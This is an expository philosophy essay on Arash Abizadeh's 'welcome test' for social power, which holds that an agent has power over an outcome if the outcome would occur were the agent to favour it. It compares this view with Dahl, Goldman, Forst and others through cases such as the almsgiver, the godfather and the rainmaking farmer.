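# The Welcome Test for Power: Power as the Capacity to Obtain Outcomes One Favours

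## What is asked when we ask who has power

Power is a basic term in political and social theory, but theorists have never agreed on what it means. Most accounts treat it as a capacity of people, groups or institutions, either to bring things about or to get others to do things. The welcome test is a recent account of this capacity. Under the test, an agent has power over an outcome only if the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, meaning preferred it all things considered. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh proposed the test in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) as an alternative to defining power by what people intend to achieve.

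Abizadeh opens with a case from the philosopher Peter Morriss. A man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief robs him. The robbery would not have happened if he had kept the wallet in his pocket, so his action is one of its causes, but it would be odd to say that he exercised power over the thief. Abizadeh adds the case of an aspiring leader who orders her would-be subjects to march and is loudly refused. Her order caused the refusal, which is evidence of how little power she has.

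Now suppose the man with the wallet is an undercover police officer who wants a known mugger to rob him. The gesture, the thief and the robbery are the same, but this time the man does exercise power, because he wanted to be robbed.

### Causing things and getting one's way

Two notions of power are relevant here. Metaphysicians write about what Abizadeh calls entity power, which is the capacity of any thing, agent or not, to cause changes. Both the almsgiver and his wallet contributed to the robbery in this sense. Agent power is the capacity of an intentional agent to obtain what it might want, including outcomes it does not want now but could come to want.

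The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between dispositions, which objects can have, and abilities, which only agents have. A glass is disposed to break when struck, whereas an ability relates an agent to an action. But agents also have powers that are not abilities in this sense, such as the power to understand a French sentence, because understanding a sentence, unlike speaking one, is not typically an action. The idea of an agent's power that is not a power to act is therefore coherent, though this does not show that anyone holds social power without acting.

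The verbs "affect" and "effect" mark the same difference for outcomes. To affect an outcome is to cause it or help cause it. To effect an outcome, as Abizadeh uses the word, is to accomplish it, in the sense of realising a preference, an intention or a plan. Morriss had already noted that, grammatically, one can affect a person but not effect one, and can effect a state of affairs that does not yet exist but not affect it. The almsgiver affected what happened in the street, but only the officer effected it. Causing an outcome is therefore not enough for effecting it. Abizadeh also holds that causing it is not necessary, which is much harder to accept.

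Having power also differs from exercising it. When a mugger was nearby, the almsgiver had the power to get himself robbed whenever he liked, but he had no reason to use it. Researchers who look only at what people visibly do will overlook this kind of power. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti 2015) recounts that the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this criticism in 1962 of the leading definition of their day. A dominant actor may keep a matter off the agenda without doing anything an observer could record. Later writers called overlooking such power the "exercise fallacy". Abizadeh uses "exercise" only for power that works through intentional actions, and "wield" for power that works with or without them.

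### Russell, Dahl and the almsgiver

Bertrand Russell, in *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. This definition works well enough for the street scene, since the officer intended the robbery and the almsgiver did not. Abizadeh objects to it, and to later writers such as John Searle who also tie power to intention, because people often get what they favour without aiming at it.

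Bachrach and Baratz attacked Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power. *The Concept of Power* proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl illustrated this with two traffic examples. A man on a street corner silently commands every driver to keep to the right, and every driver does, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman at an intersection does have power, because he sends cars left or right when they would have gone straight ahead. The man on the corner is the reverse of the almsgiver, since he gets exactly what he wants but contributes nothing to it.

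Dahl also gave a measure. Take the probability that B does the thing if A acts in a certain way, and subtract the probability that B does it if A does not:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The amount of power Dahl has, through this threat, over whether Jones reads the book is M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If M is zero, A has no power over B, because B's conduct is statistically independent of A's.

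M can also fall below zero. Dahl imagines a father who asks his son to stay home on Saturday and mow the lawn. Whenever he asks, the boy goes swimming, though he would otherwise have stayed home. Here M is −1, and Dahl is willing to call this "negative power", while admitting that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. He says that neither the measure nor the notion of negative power depends on what A intends. Someone has to decide which responses count as positive, and A's intent is only one possible basis for deciding.

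By this formula, the almsgiver does have some power over the thief with respect to the robbery, because a thief is more likely to rob a man whose wallet is out than one whose wallet is in his pocket, which makes M positive. Dahl's verbal description of his idea mentions a successful attempt by A to get B to do something. That would exclude the almsgiver, who attempted nothing of the kind. But the formula has no term for an attempt or for what A wants. It measures how far one person's conduct affects another's, not whether anyone has accomplished anything.

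### Power to and power over

Dahl defines power as power-over, a relation between one agent and another. The rival tradition starts from power-to, a relation between an agent and an outcome. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds both in Thomas Hobbes. In the *Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes identified power with the excess of one man's power above another's, which is power-over, reasoning that equal powers opposed destroy each other. In *Leviathan* (1651), he described power as an agent's present means to obtain some future apparent good, which is power-to. Morriss also treats power as power-to, defining it as the capacity to effect outcomes.

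Most theorists who have considered how power-over relates to power-to now treat power-over as a kind of power-to. Parietti argues briefly that power over someone is not power at all unless it is the power to do, obtain or hinder something. Even Steven Lukes, whose account of power over others appeals to their interests, came to accept that power-to is prior. Pamela Pansardi partly disagrees. *Conversation analysis and power* reports her view that both expressions refer to the same social facts, because getting an outcome in society involves changing somebody else's incentives. Morriss replied in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that she had made a substantive point about how much people depend on one another, but that it does not undermine the concept of power as an ability.

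The reply seems right, and it matters here because the welcome test is a test of power-to. It relates an agent's preference to an outcome. The outcome may be another person's action, as when the officer gets the mugger to rob him, but it need not be. In his 2023 paper, Abizadeh also denies that social power must be able to overcome resistance, an assumption he traces to Max Weber. People can bring about many outcomes in society because others help them.

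Parietti makes a more radical objection that also bears on the welcome test. He argues that nearly all definitions of power are circular. If we define A's power over B by whether A *can* get B to do something, "can" already means "has the power to". Abizadeh's description of the core of agent power as the *capacity* to obtain what one might want is open to the same charge. The test itself fares better because it replaces "can" with a conditional, whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, which contains no synonym of power. Parietti could still object that a condition for detecting power doesn't explain what power is, just as the signs used to diagnose a civil war may not define it. But that condition is most of what we need to find out who has power, and how much.

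### What the concept is for

Ordinary usage will not decide between these definitions. Abizadeh concedes that "effect", "wield" and the rest are terms of art, and says that he does not rely on how they sound to readers. He argues from cases that seem plainly to involve power, but a stubborn opponent could describe those cases in other words. He therefore also takes from Morriss a question that helps constrain the dispute: what do people need the concept for? Morriss names three purposes. The practical one is working out how to fulfil our aims, including whom it would be useful to influence. The moral one is allocating responsibility and blame. The evaluative one is appraising a society's arrangements by how they distribute power. A definition is good to the extent that it picks out what these purposes require.

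The practical purpose lends some support to Dahl's account. He mentions the Legion of Decency, a Catholic body that rated films in the United States, whose disapproval sometimes seemed to attract moviegoers. A film producer would want to know about this effect whether or not the Legion welcomed it. For such purposes, knowing what an agent affects can be as useful as knowing what it can accomplish. Abizadeh's own practical argument is about people whose wishes others fulfil unasked. Such people are worth influencing even though they do nothing, because whoever shapes their preferences shapes the outcome.

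The difference between affecting and effecting is sharper when we assign blame. Nobody should hold the almsgiver responsible for the robbery just because he helped cause it. But concern with moral responsibility has also led many theorists to define power more narrowly than Abizadeh does. They reason that people are answerable only for their choices and what follows from them, and that power goes with responsibility, so power has to work through choices. Abizadeh rejects the first premise. People resent a friend who keeps forgetting an important occasion, or who takes pleasure in another's pain, though neither is chosen. He argues that such states are open to blame because they respond to the person's own judgments, as all-things-considered preferences also do.

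He does not conclude that everyone with power is equally to blame. When an agent has power without having made a choice, he thinks criticism is still appropriate but coercive punishment by the state may not be. He also suspects that we shouldn't resent someone who gets his way only because many others share his preferences. A reader who keeps the premise about choice will derive a narrower concept of power from Morriss's moral purpose. That premise is disputed in the theory of responsibility, and no definition of power can settle the dispute.

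Abizadeh's case is stronger when we ask who has power in order to evaluate a society. Men in a patriarchal society often get what they prefer because others are disposed to defer to them, and an appraisal that counted only deliberate acts would miss a large part of the inequality. This could be called "privilege" instead of "power", but privilege implies hierarchy, and the same mechanism can work for everyone. If people reliably follow a norm of giving up their seats to anyone in physical hardship, everyone can count on a seat when they need one, without asking. Abizadeh wants a single term for both situations so that we can ask how evenly power is distributed in a society.

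### The assumptions under attack

The welcome test is part of Abizadeh's attack on two widely shared intuitions. One is that an agent's power works only through the agent's intentional actions. Abizadeh's counterexamples include a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he has said a word. The first opponents he names, Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, hold that a person who gains without acting is a passive beneficiary or, in Dowding's phrase, enjoys "systematic luck".

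The other intuition is that having power over an outcome means being able to help cause it. The abstract of Abizadeh's paper distinguishes this from the further assumption that a cause must make a difference to what happens. Dahl's definition includes that assumption, since it requires B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Yet if three men push a car over a cliff and any two would have been enough, none of them individually made a difference, but it is hard to deny that each helped cause the fall.

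In 1957 Dahl declined to identify power with cause because he wanted to avoid the philosophical problems of causation. He still required that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between A and B, and he advised that a researcher who finds no connection need proceed no further. Abizadeh describes an assassin who watches, rifle ready, in case a rival fails to kill the man they both want dead. The rival succeeds, and the assassin never fires. Under Dahl's rule, a researcher would presumably rule out the assassin at once, since nothing passed between him and either of the other two. On Abizadeh's account, the assassin had the power to ensure the death and exercised it.

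## The welcome test, before and after the event

Abizadeh states the welcome test in two versions because people ask about power both after an event and before it. To judge whether an agent wielded power to obtain an outcome, we use the ex post test: "Was the outcome favored by the agent?" To judge what an agent has the power to obtain, whether or not it ever tries, we use the hypothetical ex ante test: "If the agent were to favor the outcome, would it obtain?"

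An aspiring leader orders her subjects to march, and they loudly refuse. Before the order, we can ask whether they would march if she favoured it. She does favour it and they stay where they are, so she lacks the power to get them to march. Afterwards, we can ask whether she favoured the refusal that her order caused. She didn't, so she wielded no power in bringing it about.

The undercover officer passes both versions of the test. If he favours a robbery, he takes out his wallet near the mugger, and the mugger robs him. Afterwards, the robbery is an outcome he favoured.

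The almsgiver also passes the ex ante test, and by the same reasoning the leader has the power to provoke a refusal. If she wanted one as a pretext for dismissing everybody, she would only have to give the order, and the same order with the same result would then be an exercise of power. This power is very specific and few people would have a use for it, so crediting a despised leader with it is less strange than it sounds.

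She can use it only if she knows how her subjects will react. The ex ante test is about what would happen if she came to favour a refusal, which depends on what she would then do. A leader who wrongly believed that her subjects obeyed every order would try something else, and might fail. Similarly, the father in Dahl's example has a son who goes swimming whenever he is asked to stay home. As long as the father doesn't see the pattern, he gets the opposite of what he wants. Once he sees it, he can keep the boy at home by saying nothing and send him swimming by asking him to stay. Dahl's measure is −1 in both situations, but by the welcome test the father goes from having no power over where his son spends Saturday to having complete power over it.

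### What it is to favour an outcome

Abizadeh takes the idea of an all-things-considered preference from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. A partial preference ranks options in one respect, such as comfort or taste, while a total preference ranks them by everything the person thinks matters. Someone may prefer staying in bed to visiting the dentist in terms of comfort, but still favour visiting the dentist all things considered.

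Abizadeh uses a choice of sorbet to show how total preferences respond to the agent's own judgement. A person may prefer vanilla to chocolate purely because of the taste, and no argument will change how vanilla tastes to her. But if she learned of a good reason not to have the vanilla, she might come to prefer the chocolate all things considered, while still liking the taste of vanilla better.

Craving something is therefore not enough for favouring it. A smoker who has resolved to quit may crave a cigarette but, all things considered, want none in the house. If a friend notices the craving and brings her a packet, the outcome fails the ex post test even though she craved it.

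Favouring also requires less than intending. People favour sunny weekends and election results in other countries without intending to do anything about them. They can even favour an outcome they don't have in mind. For example, the godfather doesn't know that a police officer is building a case against him when his henchmen kill the officer. Abizadeh still counts the killing as welcome, because the godfather, given his objectives, would have wanted it if he had known about the case. This stretches the ex post test, since the godfather had no actual attitude to the killing. "Favoured" has to cover whatever follows from an agent's settled aims together with facts he is unaware of. If we credit him with too much knowledge, what he favours will be hard to distinguish from what is good for him, and Abizadeh's account concerns only what he favours.

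Preferences are also comparative, so the answer can depend on the alternative we have in mind. Suppose a man hands over his wallet at gunpoint. He would rather have kept it without being shot, so the robbery as a whole is unwelcome to him. But once the gunman has threatened him, he prefers handing over the wallet to being shot, and doing so saves his life. It seems right that he has some power over whether he survives but none over whether he faces the choice. We get these answers only if we specify which outcome we are asking about and what would have happened instead.

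### Power that its holder does not want

People sometimes have power they would rather not have, which looks like a counterexample to any test that uses the word "welcome". Abizadeh's example is John Stuart Mill, who lamented the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. It would be absurd to conclude that Mill had less legal power than other husbands because he disapproved of it.

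The objection rests on a confusion between having a power and the outcomes the power can secure. Mill did not welcome the power. But if he had come to favour some outcome concerning his wife that the law left to husbands, he would have got it, which is all the ex ante test requires. By the same test, he lacked the power to release his wife from legal subjection. He favoured her release, but it did not come about because it required a reform of the law. As Abizadeh says, Mill was powerless to give up his power, but this does not imply that he lacked it.

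The case is harder if Mill's principles were so firm that he could not have wanted to use the law against his wife. The ex ante test then supposes a preference that he was incapable of forming. The same problem arose in the debate about free will. G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that to say someone could have acted otherwise is to say that she would have done so if she had chosen to. Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 that this conditional can be true of someone who could not have acted otherwise, because her psychology prevented her from making the choice. Many philosophers thought this objection fatal.

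It does less damage to an account of power. We wouldn't want to say that a husband's legal power over his wife shrinks as his character improves. Victorian marriage law gave Mill and a brutal husband the same amount of power, although the brutal man's wife had far more to fear. The ex ante test gives this result because we apply it by supposing that the agent has the preference, regardless of how likely he is to form it. This makes the test less helpful for working out whom to influence, since there is little point in lobbying someone who will never be persuaded.

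### Why one conditional is not enough

Nobody has power over the sunrise, yet it can pass both versions of the welcome test. Suppose a woman favours the sun's rising tomorrow. It rises, so the outcome passes the ex post test. It was also true beforehand that if she favoured the sunrise, it would happen, so the outcome passes the ex ante test too.

This is not a problem for agential power, because the sun does not rise through anyone's intentional actions. But elicitory power requires only that the welcome test be met. If the ex ante test is just this one conditional, everyone has elicitory power over the sunrise and everything else that is bound to happen.

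Let O stand for the outcome and F(O) for the agent's favouring it, and let □→ mean "if the one were the case, the other would be". The one-way reading of the ex ante test is:

F(O) □→ O

On David Lewis's influential account, a conditional of this kind is true whenever both its parts are true. So anyone who favours an outcome that occurs also passes the one-way test. After the event, the one-way test adds nothing to the ex post test.

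The two-way reading adds what would happen if the agent favoured the opposite:

F(O) □→ O, and F(not-O) □→ not-O

Abizadeh introduces the ex ante test in the one-way form. Later, when he separates elicitory power from mere benefit, he says the same test requires outcomes to vary systematically with the agent's preferences. This stronger requirement excludes the sunrise, which would happen whatever the woman preferred. It also excludes a public water supply, which would keep providing water to a resident who came to prefer kombucha.

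A strict version of the two-way reading would require both conditionals to hold on the particular occasion. Abizadeh's looser requirement is variation "in this context in general". If an agent's preferences neither cause the outcome nor help ensure it, he requires only that a contrary preference would have prevented it on at least some of the occasions when it might have happened.

In one of Abizadeh's cases, a farmer has a machine that can make it rain on a dry day but cannot stop the rain on a wet one. She needs rain today and intends to use the machine if necessary, but it rains anyway, so she doesn't use it. On the strict reading, she had no power over the rain today, because it would have rained whatever she preferred. Abizadeh holds that she did have the power to ensure it, since she would have used the machine if the sky had stayed clear.

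The table compares the readings for the case where Dahl's father has not yet noticed the pattern and says nothing when he would like his son to go swimming.

| Agent and outcome | If the agent favours it | If the agent favours the opposite | One-way | Two-way, this occasion | Two-way, across occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: the robbery | Happens | Does not happen | Pass | Pass | Pass |
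| Leader: the march | Does not happen | Does not happen | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Anyone: the sunrise | Happens | Happens | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Farmer: rain on a dry day | Happens | Does not happen | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Farmer: rain on a wet day | Happens | Happens | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Father: the son stays home | Does not happen | Happens | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The farmer on a wet day differs from someone watching the sunrise only in what would have happened on other days. The father's case shows that outcomes must vary in the agent's favour, and not merely with the agent's preferences. His son's conduct varies perfectly with the father's preferences, but in the wrong direction.

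The looser reading requires us to decide which other occasions belong to the context. If we included occasions on which an ordinary taxpayer was finance minister, she would have power over the tax rate. That is obviously too generous, but Abizadeh gives no general rule for deciding which occasions count. People who agree on the test could therefore still disagree about who has power, because they consider different occasions relevant.

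### Goldman's analysis

The philosopher Alvin Goldman had already analysed power in terms of what people want. In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), he wanted a framework precise enough for empirical questions, such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country, and for normative ones, such as how power is related to freedom. In outline, his two-way analysis is that a person has power over an issue, such as whether it rains, if it would turn out as he wanted, whichever outcome he wanted.

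Goldman is therefore asking a slightly different question from Abizadeh, who traces the rainmaking machine to Goldman's paper. On a wet day, the farmer can see to it that it rains, but she has no say in whether it rains, because she could not have had a dry day. So she has the power to obtain one outcome without having power over the issue. "Power over the rain" can mean either, and distinguishing the two removes much of the apparent conflict between the strict and loose readings.

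They do disagree about whether power requires action. Abizadeh lists Goldman among the theorists who hold that power must operate through what the agent does. That requirement excludes the sunrise, even on a one-way reading. Abizadeh drops it for elicitory power, so only the variation of outcomes with preferences can then distinguish power from good fortune. The exact wording of the two-way requirement therefore matters much more.

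### Wants that adapt to outcomes

Suppose a landlord sets the rent each year without regard to what the tenant wants, and the tenant has trained himself to want whatever he gets. When the rent goes up, he reflects that high rents keep the street quiet, and he comes to prefer the increase, all things considered. When it goes down, he is glad of the money. After ten years, he has come to favour every rent he has paid.

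He passes the ex post test every time. In a record of his preferences and his rents, the two would also match perfectly in both directions. Someone who checked the two-way reading against this record would conclude that he had as much power over his rent as the godfather has over his henchmen.

The tenant has no power over the rent, because his preferences adjust to it and it would be the same whatever he wanted. If the landlord had decided on an increase and the tenant wanted the old rent back, he would still pay the new rent. By contrast, the godfather's henchmen would act differently if he wanted something different.

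The tenant passes the test if we read its conditionals in a way that allows what philosophers call backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed fact back to its cause and then forward to the cause's other effects. We might say that if he had favoured a lower rent, it would have been because the landlord had lowered it, and so the rent would have been lower. If the welcome test allowed this, anyone could acquire power over anything by learning to like it. So we have to start by changing the preference, and then ask what happens to the outcome.

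Requiring that the preference come first does not help. The tenant might read the landlord's mood in December and adjust his wants before he hears about the new rent in January. Dahl met a similar difficulty when he and two colleagues used roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. A senator who guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way, can rank as very influential while influencing nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The chameleon's vote comes before the result, as an influential senator's would. He adapts his votes rather than his wants, but as with the tenant, the match with the outcome is evidence of good prediction, not power.

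A complete ban on backtracking would cause trouble for Abizadeh, however. One of his cases is a small business owner who cannot move away, in a place where the government keeps taxes low for fear that other owners will leave. Taxes vary with the immobile owner's preference only because the other owners share his economic position and so tend to want what he wants. His preference has no effect on the government, so if we changed it and left theirs alone, the tax rate would stay the same. Since Abizadeh counts him as having power, when we suppose that his preference is different, we have to suppose that theirs are different too.

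The tenant does differ from the immobile owner in that the rent helps explain the tenant's preference, whereas the tax rate does not explain why the owner wants low taxes. He wants them because of his economic position, and taxes are low because others share that position. Abizadeh's cases would all fit the rule that the outcome must not help explain the preference, though he doesn't state it. This rule is weaker than requiring the preference to help explain the outcome. Anyone who thinks power requires the stronger condition will side with Barry and Dowding and call the immobile owner merely lucky.

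### Whether the test allows for degrees

The welcome test, as Abizadeh states it, has a yes-or-no answer for each agent and each outcome, but we often want to know who has more power. Goldman (2015), in *What Is Democracy (and What Is Its Raison D’Etre)?*, argues that a democratic system is one with substantial, though not necessarily perfect, equality of political power, and that how much equality it needs depends on the context. This only makes sense if one person can have more political power than another and we can tell roughly by how much.

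Counting the outcomes for which an agent passes is a poor measure of power, because we can divide outcomes as finely as we like and a count would treat the leader's power to provoke a refusal as equal to a power to raise an army. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker 1964), the political scientist William Riker describes a more careful measure, using a grid in which one participant chooses the row and another the column. Each choice rules out part of the grid, and a participant has more power the smaller the range of outcomes left open. This measure gives degrees of power, but it ignores what anyone wants. The refused leader would get credit for narrowing the range, since giving her order makes a quiet afternoon impossible.

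Another approach is to replace "would obtain" with a probability. In Lukes (2012), in *Power and luck*, the discussion of rational choice theories includes Barry's view that power is the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. Barry measures an agent's decisiveness by an increase in probability. A similar measure for the welcome test, which Abizadeh does not propose, would be:

D = P(O, if A favoured O) − P(O, if A favoured not-O)

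D resembles Dahl's M, but with the agent's preference in place of the agent's conduct. To avoid the problem of the tenant, the probabilities have to be those of what would happen if we changed the preference, not frequencies from a record. For the sunrise, D is 1 − 1 = 0. For the officer, D is 1 − 0 = 1 if the mugger is completely reliable. If a new road would have a 70 per cent chance of going ahead with a minister's support and a 30 per cent chance with her opposition, D is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

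D can also cover more than one occasion. Suppose it rains naturally on three days in ten. The farmer would have rain every day if she always wanted it, and on three days in ten if she never wanted it. Her D over the whole period is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, although it is zero on any day when it rains naturally.

The same method works for people who need each other's help, such as the three men at the cliff, any two of whom can push the car over. For each man, there are four possibilities: both of the others push, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. His own preference decides the outcome in the two cases where exactly one of the others pushes, so if the four cases are equally likely, D is one half. Abizadeh also gives each man a degree of power, but bases it on how much the man's action contributes to the fall, not on the welcome test. Three different pairs of men would be enough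 to push the car over, and each man belongs to two of them, so his push is a partial cause of the fall.

Neither way of measuring accounts for cost. Suppose two people could each get a newspaper to print a retraction, one by telephoning the owner and the other by spending her savings on lawyers. If each came to favour the retraction at the price she would have to pay, each would get it, and D could be the same for both. Most people would say the one who only has to telephone has more power.

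## Outcomes that are favoured but not intended

The undercover officer both favoured the robbery and intended it. But people also get things they favour while aiming at something else. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts her prices to clear old stock, and a rival she has always disliked goes out of business as a result. She welcomes the closure, but she didn't intend it. Theorists who define power by intended effects would deny that she exercised power over the rival. Abizadeh's answer depends on how the shopkeeper's attitude to the rival was related to her decision.

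### The case for intended effects

Several theorists since Russell have tied power to intention. The sociologist Dennis Wrong defines power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others, and he counts force, manipulation, authority and persuasion as forms of it. The philosophers John Searle and Rainer Forst also make intention a condition of exercising power, each to exclude something in particular.

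Loddo explains in *The Background Power in Searle's Social Ontology* that Searle set two conditions on power to exclude Michel Foucault's picture of it as a force present everywhere in society. Nobody exercises power without intentionality, and we should be able to say exactly who has the power to get whom to do what. These conditions still allow for what Searle calls "Background power", the pressure to follow a community's unwritten norms about dress, sex and acceptable opinions. Any member could enforce such a norm against any other, and he thinks the pressure has an intentional content, roughly that we conform.

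Loddo tests the intention condition with the case of involuntary laughter. A man bursts out laughing at someone's ridiculous behaviour, and that person stops. The laugh works as a punishment for breaking a norm, but the man did not choose to laugh and may not know that it had any effect. Loddo distinguishes exercising Background power from being an instrument of it, as the man is here. That seems right, even if the man dislikes eccentrics and is pleased with the result. So being pleased with an outcome is not enough for exercising power, and anyone who drops the requirement of intention has to replace it with another.

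Forst (2013), in *Noumenal Power*, treats power as the capacity to move people by giving them reasons. In his sense, an argument, a lie or a threat can each give someone a reason to do what she would not otherwise have done. To count as an exercise of power, the effect must be what the power-holder intends. If it is only a side effect, Forst calls it influence. His example is a patriarchal society in which women go on following the rules when the patriarch is away, or has stopped trying to dominate anyone. This is influence because nobody is intentionally exercising power over them. On his view, social structures give people opportunities to exercise power but do not exercise it themselves.

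Forst (2018) links this restriction to responsibility in *Noumenal power revisited*. He holds that injustice is attributable to agents, including collective agents such as a class. If we say unjust structures exercise power over us, we may stop asking who benefits from them and who could change them but doesn't.

In the same reply to his critics, Forst relaxes the condition. He considers a bureaucrat whose rank secures obedience without his doing anything. If the bureaucrat knows this and relies on it, he is exercising power. If he is unaware of it, he still has power and his position still has effects, but he isn't exercising power. When people obey because of someone's standing, Forst counts this as an exercise of power if that person intended it or "knowingly accepted" it. This condition goes somewhat beyond intended effects, because we can knowingly accept things we would rather avoid,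 such as the side effects of a medicine.

Restricting power to intended effects handles the almsgiver and the refused leader correctly. It also gives a historian or a court something definite to look for, since intentions often leave evidence in plans and orders, while unspoken satisfaction with a result may leave none.

But the restriction may also demand more deliberation than people usually engage in. White (1971), in *Power and Intention*, argued that much of the debate about intention overstates the role of reasoning in human behaviour. He concluded that exercising power normally requires only a "favorable attitude" to the effects. He said he chose the word "favorable" because it is so general, but concluded that this generality makes a precise analysis of power impossible. Abizadeh keeps the favourable attitude but tries to state precisely how it must be connected to what the agent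 does.

### From favouring an outcome to exercising power

His argument concerns agential power, the kind that works through intentional actions. We can set it out in four steps.

1. If someone has exercised power in bringing about an outcome, she must favour that outcome. This is the welcome test.
2. To exercise agential power is to exercise agency, and people exercise agency in their intentional actions. So the outcome must come about by way of her intentional actions. This is the intentional action test.
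3. What makes an action intentional is the intention on which the agent acts, and this intention responds to her other attitudes. So the attitude that makes the outcome welcome must help explain the intention on which she acts. This is the linkage test.
4. If she intends the outcome, she meets the linkage test. But her favouring the outcome can help explain her intention even when she intends something else.

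Someone who defines power by intended effects can accept the first three steps. The dispute is about the fourth.

Abizadeh borrows Searle's term "intention-in-action" for the intention in step 3, which is the intention a person has in doing something, whether or not she planned it. A driver who brakes when a dog runs into the road has an intention-in-action, although she had no plan to brake.

The man who laughed involuntarily fails the intentional action test, however pleased he was. The shopkeeper passes it because she cut her prices intentionally and this closed the rival's shop. But if she was glad about the closure only because she disliked the rival, and her dislike played no part in her decision to cut prices, she fails the linkage test. In that case she did not exercise power in closing the shop, even though she caused the closure and favoured it.

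It matters how the preference explains the intention. Suppose a man hopes his uncle's restaurant will fail, because his uncle would then have to retire. He is so ashamed of this hope that he offers to do the accounts for free. He does them honestly but badly, and the restaurant fails. He favoured the failure, it came about through his intentional actions, and his favouring it explains why he offered to help. Yet he surely did not exercise power in ruining his uncle.

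Abizadeh requires that the link be "appropriate", and this case shows why that qualification is needed. The nephew's hope caused his intention by making him ashamed, not by giving him a reason to do the accounts. The linkage test gives the right answer only if the preference explains the intention as one of the agent's reasons for acting, or at least as part of what motivates her towards outcomes of that kind.

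### Preferences that explain an intention

Abizadeh's first example of a favoured but unintended outcome comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny and draws on the comedies of Plautus. The god of a Roman household ensures that whenever Master sets out to treat Slave badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. At first, Master never gets what he wants, so he fails the welcome test and exercises no agential power over how Slave fares. Once he notices the pattern, he forms the intention of treating her well whenever he wants her to suffer, and she suffers when he acts on it.

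Master now welcomes the result, and his actions bring it about. Abizadeh still regards it as unintended, since Master acted on the intention to treat her well. But Master formed that intention because he wanted her to suffer, so his preference directly explains it, and he meets the linkage test.

A defender of intended effects can reasonably reply that once Master understands the household, he has a plan whose aim is Slave's suffering, and we ordinarily say that people intend the aims of their plans as well as the steps. Abizadeh can insist that only the intention guiding the particular action counts, but it is doubtful that anyone can sincerely intend to treat someone well while expecting and hoping to fail. Dahl's father does not face this difficulty when he sends his son swimming by asking him to stay at home, because he only has to say the words, and he straightforwardly intends the swim.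 So Bumbling Master does not settle the matter, and Abizadeh needs a case in which the agent has no plan to produce the outcome.

"The Welcome Test for Power: Power as the Capacity to Obtain Outcomes One Favours" gives the example of a film mogul who uses his hold over women's careers to coerce them into sex. His abuses have two further consequences that he does not intend. Women in the industry learn to fear him, so people on his film sets come to defer to his artistic judgement. And after years of apparent impunity, the police arrest him and a court sends him to prison. At the time of the abuses, he favours the deference but not the imprisonment.

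The mogul plainly exercised power in committing the rapes, which he intended. Abizadeh holds that the mogul also exercised power in producing the deference. His preference for a subservient film set did not lead him to abuse anyone. If it had, he would have intended the subservience too. But it is an instance of a more general preference for subordinating women, which helps explain why he formed the intentions he did. An intention to make the set subservient would also have been consistent with those intentions. Abizadeh says that in this weaker, extended sense, favouring the deference explains the mogul's intention. The mogul did not favour his imprisonment, so he did not exercise power in causing it.

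This seems to capture something the intended-effects view misses. An account of what the mogul accomplished by abusing women should include the deference. Calling it an accident would misdescribe both him and the industry.

The linkage test has a problem, because a preference can be as general as we like. Suppose the shopkeeper was pleased about her rival's closure because it would bring her more customers. Then she favoured it as part of wanting her shop to prosper, which is also why she cut her prices. By the reasoning about the mogul, she exercised power over the rival, which is defensible because taking trade from competitors is part of making a shop prosper. But if she merely disliked the rival, we could still say that she wanted her life to go well, and that this explained both the price cut and her pleasure at the closure. Such reasoning would link nearly every welcome by-product to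 the agent's intention, so the test would exclude almost nothing.

Abizadeh does not say how general the preference may be. A reasonable limit would be to count only preferences that help explain why the agent did this particular thing. Wanting one's life to go well lies behind nearly everything a person does, so it can't explain why the shopkeeper cut her prices rather than advertising. The mogul's preference for subordinating women does explain why he used his position as he did. Some cases will still be borderline, so White's pessimism about precision is partly justified.

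The mogul also shows how Abizadeh's account differs from Forst's relaxed condition. If the mogul noticed the deference and let it continue, Forst could count it as something he knowingly accepted, and the two accounts would agree. But if he wanted deference and believed, out of vanity, that his talent earned it, he didn't know that fear of his abuses was producing it. On Forst's view, the deference is then presumably only an effect of his power. On Abizadeh's view, he exercised power in producing it, because what matters is what he wanted and how this explains his actions. I think Abizadeh's answer is better if we are asking how far the mogul got his way, and Forst's if we are asking what he knew he was doing.

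### Favouring the whole package

Some people act without preferring any particular result. Abizadeh borrows White's case of a prime minister who cannot reliably predict the results of any course open to her, and so intends no particular consequence beyond the action itself. Abizadeh argues that if power extended only to intended effects, the prime minister's high office would give her no agential power over anything beyond her own actions, which is absurd.

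Abizadeh accepts that the problem can sometimes be solved by saying that she intends to fulfil her general objectives and chooses whatever seems most likely to do so. But she has no such general intention if she is acting out of habit, applying a rule of thumb without reflection, or following a procedure because she thinks it her duty regardless of the results. This is so even if her action happens to further her objectives.

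To make the case clear, Abizadeh assumes that the agent is indifferent between all the results that might follow, so no preference about the results, particular or general, can explain her intention. She does favour bringing about the results herself, whatever they are. Abizadeh calls this favouring her own "power efficacy". She favours a package consisting of her action, its consequences and her own efficacy in producing them. Because her attitude to this package explains why she acts as she does, Abizadeh concludes that she exercises power in bringing about everything in it.

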